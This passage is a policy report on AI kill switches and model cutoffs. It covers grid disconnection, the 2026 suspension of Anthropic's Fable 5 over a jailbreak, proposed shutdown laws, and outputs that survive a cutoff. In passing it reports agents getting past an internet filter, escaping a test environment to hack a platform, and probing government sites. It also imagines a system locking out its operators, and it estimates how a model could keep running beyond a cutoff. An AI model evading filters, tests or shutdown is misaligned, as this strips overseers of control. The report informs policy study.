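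So data centres disconnect from the grid automatically, within seconds, and keep computing. They would respond the same way if a utility cut their power on purpose. None of these events shows how long a site could keep running if the utility refused to reconnect it. The 2024 event suggests at least hours, and after that it depends on fuel. The authorities would have to block fuel deliveries or send people in to stop the generators, and if they can enter the building, they can switch off the servers directly.

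Cutting off many sites at once would also disturb everyone else's electricity. The July 2026 drop was about 3% of PJM's load, but monitoring devices recorded voltage swings from Chicago to Boston and Miami for roughly ten minutes. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, and no widespread blackout occurred. Still, a government that wanted to disconnect much more than three or four gigawatts would be wise to do it in stages, which would take longer.

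Cutting grid power may become less effective in future. Because grid connections take so long, developers in the US, the UK and continental Europe have proposed 181 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants on their own data centre sites, 90% of it in the US. Refresher's *Hrozba pro klima*, which reports these figures from the research company BloombergNEF, adds that developers call the plants temporary but may find it cheaper to keep them. Many of the plants may never be built, but cutting the grid connection at a site that has one would not force a switch to backup power.

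### Rules written for power shortages

Grid operators have some authority to disconnect large customers, and Texas has gone furthest in requiring the equipment to do so. Its Senate Bill 6 applies to customers that draw 75 megawatts or more and connect in January 2026 or later. Utility Dive reports that these customers must install shutoff equipment before they connect, and that utilities may disconnect them during "firm load shed", the deliberate blackouts that operators order when supply can't meet demand. The law firm Perkins Coie wrote that regulators had not finished the implementing rules and planned to adopt them during 2026.

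The law would therefore put a working switch at new large sites, but authorises its use only in a grid emergency. It leaves out older and smaller sites, and it may not require anyone to stop computing. A House committee version of the bill, published by the Texas Legislature, lets the grid operator tell a large customer either to start its backup generators or to reduce its load, so a data centre could comply by starting its generators and continue computing.

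The US Energy Department also told East Coast data centres to run on their backup generators during a heatwave, so that homes could have more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Switching to backup relieves a power shortage, but it would not help in an AI emergency because the data centre keeps computing. Authority to order that switch is therefore a poor substitute for authority to order a shutdown.

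PJM is now considering "ride-through" standards, which would require data centres to stay connected to the grid through brief disturbances. These would make accidental disconnections rarer, but backup generators could still keep data centres running if their grid power were cut deliberately.

### How many machines can run one copy?

All of these methods require knowing where the compute is. Colgan and colleagues point out that serving a model takes far less compute than training it, so the sites that can run a system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have trained it.

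DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, shows how small such a site can be. It has 671 billion weights, and at one byte each they fill about 671 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 accelerator, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory:

671 / 141 ≈ 4.8, so at least five accelerators

A standard server holds eight chips with a total of 1,128 gigabytes of memory. After the model's weights are loaded, more than 450 gigabytes remain for the working memory that long reasoning traces need. One complete copy therefore fits in a single server about the size of a large suitcase. Large hosts often spread a model over many more chips because this makes each token cheaper, but the model can run without them. A model with twice as many weights would need two such servers, or one server with newer chips that hold more memory.

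Such a server draws about 10 kilowatts, or perhaps 13 with cooling, roughly as much as a home car charger. It would take nearly 6,000 of these servers to reach the 75-megawatt threshold in Texas. A hundred would draw 1.3 megawatts, less than a fiftieth of the threshold.

No public register counts these servers, though Al Ramiah and colleagues propose one. Electricity use gives a rough idea of how many there are. CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity as some* reports a Harvard study of 403 very large US data centres, which used 82 terawatt-hours in the year to April 2025. That averages 9.4 gigawatts, or 23 megawatts per site, enough for about 1,800 eight-chip servers at each. Much of this electricity ran ordinary computing, but a tenth of it would have run about 70,000 such servers, each able to hold a copy of the model. The US now has more than twice as many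 large sites, with another 2,000 planned or under development, and the study left out smaller data centres, company server rooms and the rest of the world.

How much this weakens a cutoff depends on what the user wants to do. A server that produced 1,000 tokens a second across several parallel attempts would use 50 million tokens, the larger budget in AISI's cyber tests, in about 14 hours. An attacker with a few valuable targets could work at that scale in a rented cabinet, and neither a utility nor a cloud regulator would have much reason to notice. A programme that needed 100,000 servers would draw 1.3 gigawatts, about a third of the load that left the Virginia grid in July 2026. Authorities could find a user of that size fairly easily, and it would have few places to move.

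Closed models are easier to shut down than this arithmetic suggests, because their weights should exist only where the developer has put them. A developer that keeps every copy on machines it controls can stop them all, however many buildings they occupy. It loses that ability once it licenses the weights for private deployment or somebody steals them. Nobody has a list of all the copies of an open-weight model. Shutting down individual sites also fails against a system that can restart elsewhere faster than the authorities can find it. Vermeer, in a paper for the research organisation RAND, finds that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against a system that has already spread worldwide.

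Small models can run outside data centers. The four-billion-weight Qwen model that matched o3-mini takes up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it fits on many gaming graphics cards. Its owner may have to wait a long time for each answer, but nobody can stop the model without taking the computer away.

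## Who can order a cutoff, and what happened when one was ordered?

A cutoff requires someone with the authority to order it and a model operator who obeys. Governments have little experience with ordering cutoffs. The clearest case so far began on 12 June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers that evening.

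### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. The two have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable 5 has more safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to selected organisations.

The government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In it, the government told the company to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

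*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported at 12:25 am that Anthropic had disabled both models. The whole process therefore took at most about seven hours, including the time Anthropic needed to read the letter and decide how to comply. Switching off the models probably took much less time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm ET | Anthropic receives the directive |
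| 12 June, late evening | Anthropic withdraws both models from all customers |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for a limited group |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 is available again |

The government restored access in stages. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first let Anthropic offer Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed off for about 19 days.

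### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic shut out Americans too because it could not reliably tell them apart from other users. An online account typically includes an email address, a payment method and a rough location, none of which proves citizenship.

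Business customers make this harder. One company's API key may serve thousands of employees and users the host never deals with directly. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, told companies to check whether foreign employees, contractors or affiliates could reach the models through office software, coding tools or automated workflows, and whether a vendor might keep sending requests to a suspended model. Anthropic could hardly have worked this out in an evening if its customers had to investigate it themselves.

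How precisely a host can cut off access therefore depends on what it already knows about its users. When Mythos 5 came back, the government and Anthropic used an approved list, which is much easier to enforce than a rule about nationality. If such a list had existed on 12 June, some hospitals, utilities or security teams might have kept their access. The government took two weeks to allow even this limited return.

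### Was the order justified?

The government feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or get around the safeguards that stop them from helping with harmful tasks. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep the public from using the advanced hacking abilities it shares with Mythos. According to Anthropic, officials believed they had learned of a way past them. Bove, citing Politico, writes that the administration had also asked the company to pull Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. The seven hours therefore cover only the time Anthropic took to obey a binding order, not any earlier argument about whether to act.

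Anthropic disputed both the evidence and the process. It reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities. It argued that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. It also distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which work in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of abilities. Nobody had shown it a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, despite thousands of hours of testing before launch.

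Anthropic argued that no developer can currently make a model that completely resists jailbreaks. It said that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied as a standard, force the industry to stop releasing new models. Its own plan was to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, watch for successful attacks and shut them down quickly. It required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to investigate attacks. Anthropic was in effect proposing to cut off individual attackers, while the government wanted to remove the model from a whole class of users.

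Independent test results give Anthropic's argument some support. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale throughout the suspension, did almost as well as the earlier Mythos Preview on the longest individual tasks in AISI's cyber tests. But those tests did not cover Mythos 5 or the disputed technique, and most public information about the technique comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in playing it down. Anthropic also conceded that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. A government could reasonably want the power to act before that happens to a model available to hundreds of millions of people.

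Despite the dispute, Anthropic supports giving the government authority to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. It objected that this order came with no specific details in writing and only verbal evidence of a bypass.

Earlier conflicts made the government's motives harder to judge. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk." Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, was less sympathetic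 to the company, arguing that it had convinced the government its product was dangerous by repeatedly saying so.

When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That is a much broader test than whether a safeguard works. Anthropic promised to give federal reviewers its frontier models before release. It also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity and a shared response plan. Such a scale might have helped in June, when the two sides had no agreed threshold for how serious a bypass had to be.

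### What the suspension tested

The suspension is good evidence that a company hosting its own model can withdraw it worldwide within hours of an order. It supports two premises of the recall claim when the host cooperates, namely that the host controls the compute and that it can stop service quickly.

Whether that is quick enough depends on the threat. The public could use Fable 5 for three days before the order, and an attacker who needed only a few answers could have obtained them in that time. Users also kept the outputs from those days after the withdrawal.

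Users still had capable substitutes. Anthropic kept its other models running, including Claude Opus 4.8, and its rivals were under no similar order. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to record which substitute model they had moved to, if any. Users therefore lost Fable 5's advantage over the next best model for their task, which may have been small for many tasks.

Anthropic also still had the weights, so it could bring Fable 5 back within a day of the controls ending. This is an advantage in a temporary emergency, because a mistaken cutoff can be reversed. But closing the service to customers does not remove the risk that someone might steal the weights or that the host might misuse them.

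Most importantly, nobody resisted the order, and Anthropic obeyed it the same evening despite thinking it was a mistake. The company had strong reasons to comply, because it was preparing to list its shares on the stock market and, as Bove notes, still relied heavily on federal contracts. A criminal group with a copied model, or a state running one in its own data centres, has no such reasons to comply.

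Girnus pointed out that earlier attempts to restrict software exports, such as the US campaign against strong encryption in the 1990s, have generally failed. The comparison is only partly apt, because Fable 5 ran on machines that its developer controlled. People could copy encryption programs and run them anywhere, so the government was trying to stop something that had already spread. If Fable 5's weights had been public, the same letter would have been about as ineffective as the encryption controls.

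Anthropic switched off the models entirely and neither side tried throttling, so the case is evidence about hosted models in general rather than about serving-time capability.

### Withdrawals that companies chose

In September 2026, OpenAI imposed a more selective restriction, pausing training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On either account, OpenAI acted without an order. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

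The pause covered only inference with tools. A model without tools can still write an attack program, but it can't run the program against a target and learn from the result. OpenAI was therefore removing much of what Goemans and colleagues call systems gain, without ruling out plain-text use of the models. This kind of cutoff is less disruptive than a full withdrawal, but it helps little if the text itself is dangerous. Press reports mostly treated the pause as a pause in training, so it is weak evidence about how customers would cope with a cutoff.

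In an ordinary product decision, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users complained, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Developers could use it through the API the whole time. A host can remove a model from an app almost at will, but the quick reversal suggests that it is harder to keep the model away from people who want it back.

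### Powers already in force

Several governments have narrow legal powers that could produce a cutoff, but none has a general power to shut off AI models. Legislators have proposed more powers.

| Power | Status, December 2026 | Who decides | Condition for acting | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | In force | Commerce Department | National security concern | Concerns foreign access |
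| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | European Commission | Action is "necessary and appropriate" | Covers the EU market |
| UK Export Control Act 2002 | In force | UK government | Controlled technology is leaving the UK | Does not reach domestic use |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Bill, not enacted | Department of Homeland Security | A listed type of incident has occurred | Large companies that serve others |
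| SAFE AI Act | Outline, not enacted | Federal government | Serious and immediate danger | Test still undefined |
| California's recommendations | Not enacted | State officials | Strong evidence of imminent catastrophe or loss of control | Need legislation |

Export controls worked quickly in June partly because they require little procedure. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual rules on public notice and judicial review. Officials could send a letter in the late afternoon and expect compliance that night. By contrast, Colgan and colleagues found that no US official could lawfully cut a data centre's power fast enough.

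But export law governs who receives a technology, not whether the technology should run. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US can count as exporting it to that person's country, which is how an export order could reach people in California. Export law gives officials no obvious way to stop an American from misusing a model. The June directive became a full cutoff only because Anthropic couldn't verify nationality; otherwise, it could have complied and kept serving every US citizen.

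Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider could comply by leaving the European market and still serve everyone else, so the measure protects Europeans more from misuse of the model within Europe than from an attacker abroad. A recall also can't retrieve existing copies of an open-weight model.

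In the UK, the government could try to use the Export Control Act 2002 to order a cutoff. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that the act doesn't mention AI but covers dual-use software and technology (items with both civilian and military uses), which could include a model. Like US export law, it mainly addresses transfers abroad. One MP has proposed an amendment to forthcoming legislation that would deal with AI systems escaping human control. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the government had rejected calls for a kill switch.

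### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed US proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It had not become law by December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

The bill would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

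- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices.
- It offers the system to third parties through an API, a hosted service or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update the definitions by rule, first within 90 days of enactment and then annually, so these limits could change.

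The bill would require companies within its scope to maintain, before any crisis, the technical ability to stop inference, cut off individual accounts or all users, and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures, including throttling the inference rate or the system's compute. The least drastic measures might not reduce capability much, for the reasons shown in the throttling tests. The bill leaves the technical standards to DHS.

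The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. First, though, the secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. This means one of the following, outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
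- the system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage;
- the system concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would carry it out itself, and according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, DHS would get no direct access to the company's servers. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, notify users where it could, and preserve the weights and operating records. It could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if DHS did not answer within five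 days. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days.

A company that disobeyed an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, the maximum fine is about 15 times its average daily income from the system. For a company that earns $50 billion a year from the system, or $137 million a day, it is about 15% of that income, and an executive might decide to pay it. The attorney general could also ask a court to force the company to comply, which would matter more for a company of that size.

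### Would the bill have covered the events that prompted it?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites two incidents in support of the bill. In June, according to the press release, the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts and shares AI models. The bill's text does not fit either problem very well, though the press release presents it as a remedy for both.

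The bypass Anthropic described had caused no deaths or large losses. Officials might argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, and the bill's wording may allow that argument. But a technique demonstrated in a controlled test would fall under the exception for structured testing. On this reading, the department would have had to wait until someone used the bypass outside a test.

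The revenue condition could also delay coverage of new models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model had earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means a particular model, no company would be covered for a new model until the next calendar year at the earliest. The department might solve this by treating a family of models as one technology, and it would have the power to change the definition.

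Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) describes the models that attacked Hugging Face in the second incident as experimental. A model kept for internal use has no outside customers and brings in no sales revenue, so an unreleased model appears to fall outside the bill even if it is more capable than anything on sale. The attack also began during a test. The department could argue that the structured test ended when the models left their controlled environment, but a law written for emergencies should not leave that question open.

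The bill gives covered companies 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it. Officials can't order a shutdown until they know about the problem, and an agent can do a great deal in that time.

The conditions for an order are therefore stricter for human misuse than for an AI system's own misbehaviour. If attackers use a model to prepare a biological weapon, the clearest basis for an order comes only after ten people have died. But a coding agent's unauthorised change to one of its own safety settings could be enough to count as an incident, even if the setting is trivial. The department's demands would then have to be proportionate.

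### California's proposal

California may act before Congress does. The Indian Express's *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that on 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom told a panel of experts to consider an emergency shutdown power. About two years earlier, he had vetoed a state bill that would have required companies to build kill switches. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations his administration published in November.

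State officials could order an immediate halt if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The federal bill instead requires that a listed incident has already occurred, though not every listed incident involves harm. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards.

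The plan would also require large developers to show that they can shut down their models. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that they would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state would then learn of a problem almost two weeks sooner, which could save more time than a faster legal order would.

Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the power would apply when a developer "cannot or will not" contain a dangerous system. An order to the developer can help only if the developer is able to act, and it may not be if copies of its model are running on someone else's servers. The state would then have to identify whoever controlled those servers and order them to act, and it would have no jurisdiction over copies in another country.

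None of this is law. Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Newsom wants them to pass the legislation before he leaves office, within 30 days of his late-November announcement. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that his successor plans to start work on the recommendations in January.

Three members of the US House of Representatives released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from leading developers and create emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, describes it as a minimum that states could exceed. If both the federal and California proposals became law, a developer could face two emergency authorities with different tests.

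### Who should decide?

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) criticise lawmakers for leaving three matters dangerously unclear: who may order a shutdown, what the order shuts off, and when it is justified. The proposals address some of this, but in conflicting ways. The federal bill names a cabinet secretary and lists incidents, while California relies on state officials and their assessment of a threat. Neither covers what a company should do if a state orders it to stop a model that federal agencies rely on.

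The sponsors' strongest argument is about preparation. Lieu's office points out that US law does not require developers of the most powerful models to maintain a working way to intervene. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares such controls to the brakes that allow a car to go fast. He argues that developers that can stop their systems will win customers and release products sooner. A requirement to build and test the controls would be useful whoever gave the order, even if the government never gave one. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an essay against the bill, begins with an imagined system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. A legal order to those operators would be useless, so only controls that the system could not alter could help.

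Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use the bill quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He told Reason that officials are more likely to misuse the power or cause new problems with it. He also fears that companies would do only what the law requires instead of competing on safety. The June order is some evidence for his concern about misuse, since many observers suspected it was political. It is also evidence against his doubt about speed, at least when the company is willing and able to obey.

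Other critics doubt that an order to one company would stop an attack. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says that an agent's harness, the software that directs the model, can be only 20 or 30 lines long and can switch to another provider if one is cut off. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee success. That goes too far, because a harness does nothing without a model, and switching to a weaker model reduces what the agent can do. But a single order does little when equally good models are on sale elsewhere, as some were in June. To withdraw a capability rather than one product, a government would have to order every provider that offers it to cut it off, but the bill would let DHS act only against a company that has had an incident.

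Clearer conditions for ordering a cutoff would help prevent both misuse and delay. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, compare the proposals with the emergency shutdown systems at refineries and chemical plants, which engineers can set to act when a measurement such as pressure passes a preset limit. Nobody has an equivalent gauge for an AI emergency, and Bureau of AI notes that phrases like "serious and immediate danger" call for judgement rather than measurement. Officials could still agree beforehand what evidence they need, such as an independent team reproducing a bypass, or proof that a model is running outside its operator's network. In June, such an agreement would have given Anthropic something specific to answer and the government a stronger defence against the charge of favouritism.

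American law determined whether users outside the United States kept access. According to Mondaq, Britain lost access without warning because a foreign government had sent a letter. The British government could not have reversed the decision. If Britain had been the one worried about Fable 5, its export law would not have let it order an American company to shut the model down worldwide. Under a treaty that left serving-time compute uncapped, the countries hosting the strongest models would have the same control over cutoffs, unless the treaty gave other countries a right to request a cutoff and required the host country to enforce it.

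## Which outputs stay useful after a cutoff?

A cutoff stops a model from doing new work, but customers keep what it has already produced. The code, proofs, designs and plans are ordinary files that customers can still copy and use, or even train another model on. The effect of a cutoff therefore depends partly on what people had the model do beforehand and how long those results stay useful.

| Output | When it loses value | What its owner still needs |
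|---|---|---|
| Proofs, protein structures, engineering designs | Hardly ever, if they are correct | People who can check and apply them |
| Software | Slowly, as bugs appear and other systems change | Programmers to maintain it |
| Knowledge of software vulnerabilities | When maintainers fix the flaw and users install the fix | Someone to write fixes, or, for an attacker, an unprotected target |
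| Plans | When events depart from them | Someone to adapt them |
| Live work, such as answering an opponent's moves | Nobody can store it | A working model, or people to replace it |

### Results that stay valid

The AlphaFold database is a large stockpile of this kind. AlphaFold is a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In July 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute expanded the free database from about a million predicted structures to more than 200 million, nearly every protein that scientists had catalogued. They could cover so many because the sequences were already known. A biologist who downloads a structure doesn't need to run AlphaFold on that protein again. If DeepMind had offered the system only as a hosted service and later shut it off, biologists would have missed it mainly for new sequences,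 such as those of artificial proteins or mutated viruses. In fact, DeepMind also published the model, so biologists could have run it themselves.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released, in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that most results took about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. The papers carry an open-source licence, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Mathematicians outside OpenAI are already in the position of customers after a cutoff, because they can use the results but can't ask the model to explain a step or try the next problem.

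A proof is useful after a cutoff only if it is correct. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have versions in Lean, a language for formal proofs, so anyone can have a computer check each logical step without the model. Experts have to read the other proofs, which can take months or years for a major result. It would therefore help to have the model write formal proofs before a cutoff.

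People can also build on a result after the model is gone. In May, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. The company says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the disproof has already inspired further work. Engineering designs stay useful about as well as proofs do, but they are harder to finish without help, because building and testing usually raise questions that the designer didn't expect.

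### Software that runs without the model

A large piece of software written with Fable 5 went into service while the model itself was suspended. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, puts the original at 535,496 lines and says the port took 11 days, with about 64 copies of the model working at once. It cost around $165,000 at public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.)

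On 17 June, five days into the suspension, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its programming tool, that ran on the new Bun. The software didn't need Fable to run. Gergely recalls in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Sumner was reluctant to discuss the project at the time because Fable was unavailable. Willison (2026) later found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's account that the port was in everyday use.

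Sumner could trust the port because he could test it without relying on the model's output about its own work. Other copies of the model reviewed each file for errors, and the finished program had to pass Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks. Even so, the port introduced 19 known bugs. One lowered the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects hit the limit.

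The team fixed all 19, but it still relies on Claude to maintain the code. An automated tester runs continuously and sends the bugs it finds to Claude, which proposes fixes for people to review. If Anthropic had shut off all its models, the programmers would have had to do this work themselves. Sumner thinks they could maintain the code, because the Rust version closely follows the Zig one they already knew. Gergely warns that a project like this needs an excellent test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the program well. A company that had neither, and had a model write its software from scratch, would probably have more trouble keeping that software running.

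### Knowledge that expires

Software flaws that attackers can exploit are the clearest case of output that goes out of date. In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to its model Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Anthropic's own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects produced 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, examined 1,752 of those the model rated most serious and confirmed that 90.6% were real.

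These findings expire more slowly than one might expect. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average leaves out unpatched flaws. By late May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws of all severities across 680 projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck counts just 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists about a fifth of the project's 37,966 findings. Most of the flaws were still open on either count. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calls the low number of patches odd and criticises the company for withholding details.

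A finding can also lose its value when someone else makes it. In an earlier look at the ledger, VulnCheck noticed several flaws that maintainers seemed to have patched before Anthropic reported them. The number of findings marked as duplicates then rose from 2 to 1,670 between 8 September and 2 November. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while reports wait. The duplicates are weaker evidence than the early patches, because some may be flaws that Anthropic's own scans found twice.

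Some findings were worthless from the start. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, went through 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). By October Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate findings. Anyone who stockpiles unchecked findings has to sort them later, possibly without the model's help.

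Attackers and defenders would both keep the flaws they had found before a cutoff. Each finished patch makes an attacker's collection less useful, so a government that shuts off a model over hacking fears has good reason to help maintainers keep patching while the model is off. VulnCheck has seen attackers exploit only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. But defenders found and reported those flaws, so the figure is weak evidence of what attackers could do with flaws they might keep secret.

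### Plans and live work

A plan stays useful as long as events follow it. A model can write alternatives before the cutoff, but their number grows quickly. If an opponent has five possible responses at each of six stages, a complete plan needs 5⁶ = 15,625 branches. Planners can leave out the unlikely branches, but an intelligent opponent will look for the ones they left out.

Intruders in a changing network have the same difficulty. Their best next step depends on what the last one revealed, and an administrator may change a password or disconnect a machine at any time. Before a cutoff, intruders could store tools and general instructions, but not decisions that depend on what they find later.

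Defenders also do some of their work in real time. At one of Anthropic's partner banks, an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Mythos Preview helped the bank notice and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. The bank could have used the model earlier to write better rules for confirming payments, and could still use those rules after a cutoff, but it couldn't have analyzed the emails and calls before they happened.

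### How much of the future a stockpile covers

A simple model combines the two limits:

coverage = share of needs foreseen × share of those outputs still valid when needed

Suppose an engineering company uses a model to stockpile designs and calculations before a cutoff. The company foresees 60% of what it will need over the next year, and 95% of that work is still valid when it is needed. The stockpile then covers 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% of the company's needs. These figures and the ones in the next example are illustrative.

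Suppose an attacker foresees half of the software flaws that would be useful later, and half of any set of findings goes out of date every 30 days. Coverage after t days is then 0.50 × 0.5^(t/30). It starts at 50% and falls to about 32% after 19 days, the length of Fable 5's unavailability, and to 6% after 90 days. A short cutoff would barely inconvenience this attacker. If only 12% of the flaws went out of date in several months, as the Glasswing patch counts would suggest, most of the collection would stay usable even through a long cutoff.

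The formula treats all needs as equally important and separate, which they often aren't. If a project needs five things and fails without any one of them, a stockpile with a 57% chance of covering each has only about a 6% chance of covering all five (0.57⁵). People or a weaker model could fill some of the gaps, so a stockpile is more useful to someone who already has skilled staff and an open-weight model than to someone who relied on the hosted model for everything.

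### Answering questions before anyone asks them

Users can anticipate more of their needs by having the model prepare for many possible questions. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested a way to do this in *Sleep-time Compute*. They split mathematics problems into background and question. The model first saw only the background and rewrote it to include conclusions that might be useful. When the question came, the model answered it using the rewritten background.

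In one problem, two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The task is to find how many stack sizes up to 2,024 let the second player force a win. Once a model has worked out which sizes are losing positions for the player to move, it has little left to do except count them.

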